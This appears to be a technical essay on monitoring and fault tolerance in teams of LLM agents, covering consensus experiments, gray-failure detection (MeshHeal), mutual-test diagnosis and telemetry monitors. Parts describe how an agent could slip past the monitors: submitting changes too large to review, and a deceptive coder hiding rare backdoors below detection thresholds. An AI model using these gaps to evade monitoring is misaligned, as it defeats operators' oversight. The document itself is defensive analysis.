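The six agreement experiments differ most in what they counted as an adversary.

| Experiment | Agents in the main tests | What the adversaries did |
|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4 to 16, Qwen3-8B or 14B | Argued for disruptive numbers |
| Anand and Pappas | 15 honest, Llama-3.2-3B | Pushed towards assigned extremes |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7, up to GPT-4o-mini | Answered normally with a weaker model |
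| Lee and colleagues | 7 or 9, up to GPT-5.6-sol | Gave weak answers and claimed full confidence |
| Jo and Park | About 10 workers and 9 to 15 evaluators, various models | Inserted advertisements, changed numbers and gave extreme scores |
| Xu and colleagues | 10, GPT-4o-mini | Changed verdicts or reasoning |

None of these papers reports a test in which an adversary equivocated (told different agents different things), and few adversaries adapted to the defence they faced. Equivocation, better-informed adversaries and unbounded delays would all make agreement harder than it was in these tests.

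Stronger models may reach agreement more easily. Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B raised valid consensus from 15.8% to 67.4%, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either. Such a model might well think of "take the lowest number" and propose it to the others. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about current frontier agents, and I found no test of consensus among such agents with real message delays or reordering.

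The results don't contradict the theorems either. A theorem that agreement is possible proves that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents asked to agree may not find it.

### Letting software run the protocol

These experiments support the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the harnesses run a proven consensus protocol and the models supply only the initial votes. They give an operator no reason to have the models run a consensus protocol by conversation instead. Each harness should sign and store its model's vote before the model reads any other monitor's view.

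Seven monitors then need seven model calls, whereas under the rules of the number game they could make 700 and still not decide. The models also no longer have to judge when the group has agreed, which the agents in that game often failed to do in time.

Discussion may still improve the votes, especially when the models are weak or have read different evidence. The harness can allow a fixed number of rounds of discussion before the final vote and keep the original votes. If an adversary persuades several monitors to change their votes, the record will then show the change.

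The same arrangement works for longer texts. If the monitors have to choose a plan, the harness can give each submitted plan an identifier and ask every model which one it accepts. Each model judges what the plans mean when it votes, so the protocol compares only identifiers. If no plan gets enough votes, the harness can refer the choice to a person.

Learned behaviour sometimes works better than fixed rules. In a test where 64 agents had to combine their private information, Waggle succeeded in 58.2% of cases, compared with about 15% for agents following fixed rules. A team could use trained coordination to share information and divide up work, where a mistake wastes some time, and leave binding decisions such as merges and removals to the protocol.

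## What if an agent answers on time, follows the protocol and is still wrong?

Suppose the security reviewer used to misjudge one change in ten and now misjudges one in five. It still opens every file, answers within a minute and signs its verdicts. This is a gray failure, in which an agent keeps answering promptly and in valid form but its work has become persistently worse. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term, which comes from research on cloud computing, to LLM agents. Healthy agents make mistakes too, so the paper counts a decline as a gray failure only if the agent has stayed below its own normal level for some time, for example because of an overfull context, a stale memory, a broken tool or a change in the underlying model.

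Ordinary machines have a similar problem. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that kept working but far below its expected speed, including processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power. An operator can find a slow processor by timing it, but timing may not reveal that a reviewer agent has become less accurate, because the agent may still respond as quickly as before.

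Heartbeats, signatures and replay all fail to detect the reviewer's decline because the reviewer's messages break no rules. Replaying its log with the same model and context would only reproduce the bad verdicts, even if a stale memory in that context caused them.

### Wrong answers without a warning

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) classifies the failures of agents that offer services to one another. A caller can observe a crash or a timeout directly, and a refusal or a partial result if the agent reports it. A "confident-wrong" answer is fluent and well-formed but incorrect, with no sign of doubt. The caller can discover the error only by testing the agent, asking a judge or checking the result. Mittal also lists drift, where an agent's reliability changes while its published description stays the same, and misrouting, where a task goes to an agent whose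 skills don't fit it. The security reviewer has drifted, and its bad verdicts are confident-wrong answers.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its title refers to an economic theory about used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise good cars won't pay extra for them, so sellers of good cars leave the market. Mittal argues that agents likewise have little reason to invest in reliability if callers can't observe it. Errors also accumulate when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

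One remedy Mittal proposes is a challenge, a task whose answer the caller already knows. For example, the monitor could send the security reviewer an old change with a known flaw. The challenge has to resemble ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may treat it differently. Mittal also proposes discarding old results whenever the model behind an agent changes.

### Agents that test one another

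An operator has a limited number of tasks with known answers, so agents may have to judge one another's real work, and the judge may itself be faulty. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) works out when diagnosis is still possible in computer hardware whose units test one another. Each unit tests some of the others and reports "pass" or "fail". Healthy units always report correctly, while faulty units may report anything. A supervisor collects all the reports and has to identify every faulty unit, knowing only that there are at most t.

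"On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems" (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967) shows that if up to t units may be faulty, identifying them all from the results of their tests on one another takes at least 2t + 1 units. With six agents, up to three of them faulty, two groups of three could each pass their own members and fail the other group, and the supervisor couldn't tell which group was faulty. The paper also shows that at least t others must test each unit. If only two agents test the security reviewer and both are faulty, their reports may be the same whether the reviewer is healthy or is a third faulty agent.

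Preparata and colleagues gave a design that meets both minimums, in which the units form a circle and each tests the next t. For seven agents and three possible faults, this takes 21 tests. Suppose B, C and D are faulty and try to protect one another:

| Tester | Reports |
|---|---|
| A | B fail, C fail, D fail |
| B (faulty) | C pass, D pass, E fail |
| C (faulty) | D pass, E fail, F fail |
| D (faulty) | E fail, F fail, G fail |
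| E | F pass, G pass, A pass |
| F | G pass, A pass, B fail |
| G | A pass, B fail, C fail |

The supervisor doesn't know which agents are faulty, but it can find a healthy one from the reports. E passed F, F passed G, and G passed A. If A were faulty, G would also be faulty for passing it, and by the same reasoning so would F and E. That would make four faulty agents, one more than the limit, so A must be healthy. A's reports then identify B, C and D.

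A trusted supervisor can therefore identify up to three faulty agents among seven, although seven monitors that have to agree without a bound on delays can tolerate only two Byzantine members. Diagnosis is easier because the supervisor does the reasoning itself and has all 21 reports. If some reports may never arrive, the supervisor can't safely wait for all of them.

A team of specialists may also have too few qualified testers. If only the planner and one coder can judge a security review, the team can't guarantee a correct diagnosis of more than two faults, however many other agents it has.

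### When a healthy reviewer is mistaken

*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) lists the assumptions behind this model: faults are permanent, healthy testers always judge correctly, faulty testers are unreliable, and at most t units are faulty. LLM reviewers don't meet the assumption about healthy testers, because a healthy reviewer can misjudge good work.

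A single mistake by a healthy agent can leave the supervisor without a valid diagnosis. Suppose all seven agents are healthy and pass one another, except that A wrongly fails B. The supervisor can't explain these results with three or fewer faulty agents. If A is faulty, so are E, F and G, which passed it. If B is faulty, so are F and G, which passed it, and the agents that passed F and G. If no agent is faulty, A should have passed B. If healthy reviewers made this mistake in 5% of tests, about 66% of rounds would contain at least one such mistake.

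LLM agents also differ from the hardware in the model because a healthy agent sometimes does bad work. B's work on this task may have deserved a failing result even though B is as reliable as ever. Barborak and colleagues describe later methods that allow for imperfect tests and for faults that come and go, so their diagnoses are probabilistic. A monitor of LLM agents likewise has to estimate how often each agent is wrong, which takes many outputs.

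### How many outputs it takes to notice

Suppose a healthy security reviewer misjudges 10% of changes, a degraded one misjudges 20%, and the monitor can check every verdict perfectly. After n verdicts, the healthy reviewer has made about 0.1n errors, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × n) = 0.3√n. The degraded reviewer has made about 0.2n errors, with a standard deviation of 0.4√n.

The monitor needs a threshold between these two averages. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations from both. The averages are 0.1n apart, so

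0.1n = 1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4) × √n,

which gives n ≈ 133. The same method gives rough figures for other cases:

| Error rates to distinguish | Quality of the checks | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | Perfect | 11 |
| 10% and 20% | Perfect | 133 |
| 10% and 20% | Catch 80% of errors, wrongly fail 5% of good work | 257 |
| 10% and 10.1% | Perfect | 980,000 |

At 20 verdicts a day, the monitor would need almost a week to detect that the error rate had doubled. By then, the reviewer would have misjudged about 27 changes instead of the usual 13. The calculation also assumes that the changes are equally difficult. If the team starts work on a harder part of the codebase, a healthy reviewer may make twice as many errors.

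### MeshHeal

MeshHeal, the system that Chen and colleagues built, combines a check of each output with a record of each agent's scores over time. It has no central supervisor. Suppose the second coder finishes a change:

1. Another agent with the relevant skill, and in good standing, scores the change three times on a scale from 0 to 1. The system uses the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores differ extremely, two reviewers score the change separately, read each other's reasons and score it again. The system then uses the average of their final scores.
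3. If that average is 0.40 or less, the reviewers write a replacement, and the team uses this instead. The low score still counts against the second coder.

These steps protect the current task before anyone has enough evidence about the coder. To collect that evidence, MeshHeal computes a shortfall for each score, which is the recent average of healthy neighbours on the same type of task minus the coder's own score. It averages the coder's last eight shortfalls to get x̄. It then compares x̄ with the average shortfalls of healthy neighbours, whose median is m and whose 25th percentile is p:

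z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Suppose the second coder's average shortfall is 0.30 and the healthy median is 0. If the healthy agents differ little from one another, the denominator is 0.10 and z is 3. If they vary more and m − p is 0.20, z is 1.5. If z is 1.2 or above, the coder becomes "watched", and two reviewers check everything it produces. After two consecutive z values of 2 or more, the system isolates the coder and gives it no ordinary work. MeshHeal needs at least three comparable scores before it changes an agent's status.

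An isolated agent produces no new evidence, so it could never show that it had recovered. MeshHeal therefore sends it a real task, called a recovery probe, once at least ten tasks have passed since its isolation or its last probe. Two reviewers check the result before anyone uses it. If z falls below 2, the agent returns to "watched", and if z later falls below 1.2, the agent returns to normal status.

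Chen and colleagues tested teams of six agents on reasoning, mathematics and specialist knowledge. They degraded two of the agents by swapping their 120-billion-parameter model for one with 1 billion parameters. MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly and used about 51,000 tokens per task. Symphony, which runs three plans in parallel and takes a vote, reached 80.7% with 115,000 tokens. A method that tracks agents' reputations used slightly fewer tokens than MeshHeal but reached only 65.3%. AutoGen did worst, at 42.4%, but this is weak evidence against central coordination because AutoGen's manager was one of the degraded agents.

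In a separate test with five runs, MeshHeal isolated one degraded agent after an average of 8.0 tasks and the other after 12.4. It kept both isolated until their original models returned, then took about 45 tasks to restore them to normal status. With one pair of models, comparing agents with their peers also kept MeshHeal from isolating any of the four healthy agents, whereas a fixed threshold on each agent's own scores isolated all four.

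These delays are short because the injected fault was so large. In one audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. MeshHeal also caught both degraded agents when the weaker model had 4 billion parameters, but no test used a fault nearly as small as an increase in errors from 10% to 20%. Eight outputs are far too few to detect that increase reliably. At those rates, a rule that flagged any agent with at least two errors in eight outputs would flag 19% of healthy agents and only 50% of degraded ones.

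The comparison also needs healthy peers that do the same work. The software team has three coders but only one security reviewer, so MeshHeal would have no peer to compare the reviewer with and would leave the reviewer's status unchanged. Challenges with known answers work better for such an agent. They also help if all three coders use the same model and a faulty update degrades them together, since none would then perform worse than the others.

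### Late and missing reviews

MeshHeal reviews every output before the team uses it, so the next step waits for the review. If a team keeps working without waiting, some reviews will be late and others may never arrive. If reviews go missing at random, the monitor only needs more time to collect enough of them. But if the delay depends on the quality of the work, the monitor's estimate becomes biased.

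Suppose the second coder has made 100 changes, of which 20 are bad. A reviewer can pass a good change quickly but may need an hour to track down a bug. If all 80 good changes have been reviewed but 10 of the bad ones are still waiting, the monitor finds 10 failures in 90 reviews, or 11% instead of the true 20%, so a degraded coder appears almost healthy.

The bias can also make a healthy coder look faulty. Suppose a healthy coder has made 10 bad changes out of 100, and busy reviewers report every bad change but only half of the good ones. The monitor then finds 10 failures in 55 reviews, or 18% instead of the true 10%, and may isolate the coder.

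The monitor can't correct this by waiting a fixed time, because there is no known limit on how long a review can take. It can report a range instead. If 70 of 100 reviews have arrived and 7 are failures, the true number of failures is between 7 and 37, depending on the missing 30. That range covers both a healthy coder and a badly degraded one, so the monitor should report "unknown".

To keep the range narrow, the harness can choose a random sample of outputs in advance and have every one reviewed, using a second reviewer if the first is late. Reviewing all 30 outputs in a random sample gives the monitor more information about the error rate than the first 70 reviews to arrive out of 100. The harness should also label each review with the number of the output it concerns. Otherwise, it could count a late review of last week's work as new evidence against a coder that has since recovered.

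An agent could exploit missing reviews. MeshHeal leaves an agent's status unchanged when there are too few comparable scores, so a coding agent could keep its normal status by submitting changes too large for anyone to finish reviewing. A harness can limit the size of a change, and can hold back a change whose review is overdue without treating the delay as proof of bad work.

### Monitoring how an agent works

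Reviews are expensive because each takes at least one model call. A telemetry monitor instead uses measurements that the harness already has, such as which tools an agent called, how long each step took and whether it returned an error. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements, then adds up how surprising the real ones are:

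S = max(0, previous S + surprise − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5, ten steps with a surprise of 1.0 each bring the total to 5, even though no single step stands out. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from healthy runs.

Its results depend greatly on where the data comes from:

| Test | Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | Telemetry monitor | 71% | 4.4% |
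| Live agents | Telemetry monitor | 54% | 17% |
| AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs | Telemetry monitor | 4.8% | Threshold set for 5% |
| Same live agents | Software checks of the results | 96% | 0% |

The 71% figure comes from a simulator that generated the measurements without a language model, and Dubey does not use it to make claims about real use. On AFTraj-2K, most failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, so the monitor had little time to gather evidence.

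The software checks in the bottom row recalculated each total from the tool results the agent had received and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in those runs, so 96% somewhat overstates how well they work. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks still caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Such checks work only where a program can determine what a correct result requires. They also wouldn't catch a plausible but wrong number returned by a tool, because the agent's total would be consistent with it. Dubey notes that no telemetry can reveal such a number without an outside reference.

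An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures with 5.2% false alarms. It caught every run where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of runs with corrupted context. On the same data, the telemetry monitor caught every run with corrupted context, so an operator can gain from using both. The models in these tests were small or fairly old, so current judges may do better.

The monitor also needs new training data whenever the agent's model changes. When Dubey trained it on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. If a provider updated the model without notice, the operator might notice the change from a sudden rise in alarms, but would still have to check whether the agent's work had become worse.

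*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues) tested a similar monitor on whole teams. The monitor caught 65% of hallucinations, compared with 21% for an LLM judge, though the judge raised fewer false alarms. Across all failure types, the monitor caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 27% of healthy runs. Half of the test runs contained failures, far more than most operators would expect. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, the same rates would give about 8 correct alarms and 264 false ones.

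An earlier paper, *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025), trained a classifier to predict failure from the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities when choosing an action. If failure seemed likely, the system restarted the conversation or the whole game. This improved results by up to 17.4% in a detective game and up to 20% in a game about sharing a fish stock. The agents took turns, so the tests didn't include delayed messages. An agent that is wrong without being uncertain is hard for such a monitor to detect. In Dubey's tests, removing the measurements of uncertainty made almost no difference.

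### One bad action in a thousand

Suppose the second coder does normal work 999 times and inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, the thousandth time. If its ordinary error rate is 10%, the backdoors raise it to about 10.1%, and the monitor would need about 980,000 outputs to detect the increase. Counting only backdoors takes fewer outputs, but even if the checks are perfect, the monitor needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

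MeshHeal's record of past scores wouldn't help either. Suppose the coder usually scores 0.89, like its peers, and the reviewers recognise the backdoor and score that change 0. The coder's average shortfall over eight outputs rises to 0.11, so z is at most about 1.1, which is below the threshold for "watched". The reviewers can replace the change, but the coder keeps its normal status. If they miss the backdoor, the score stays high and the record doesn't show it.

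A deceptive coder could also behave perfectly through thousands of ordinary tasks and challenges, waiting to misbehave until a change affects the payment system. Its past error rate would be of little use in predicting whether that change is correct, because its errors wouldn't be random.

The operator therefore has to check individual actions, and false alarms are another reason to check only the irreversible ones. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good work, checking all of the team's 10,000 daily steps would produce about 500 false alarms a day. Checking only the 100 irreversible steps would produce about five, and a person could investigate each one before the action goes ahead.
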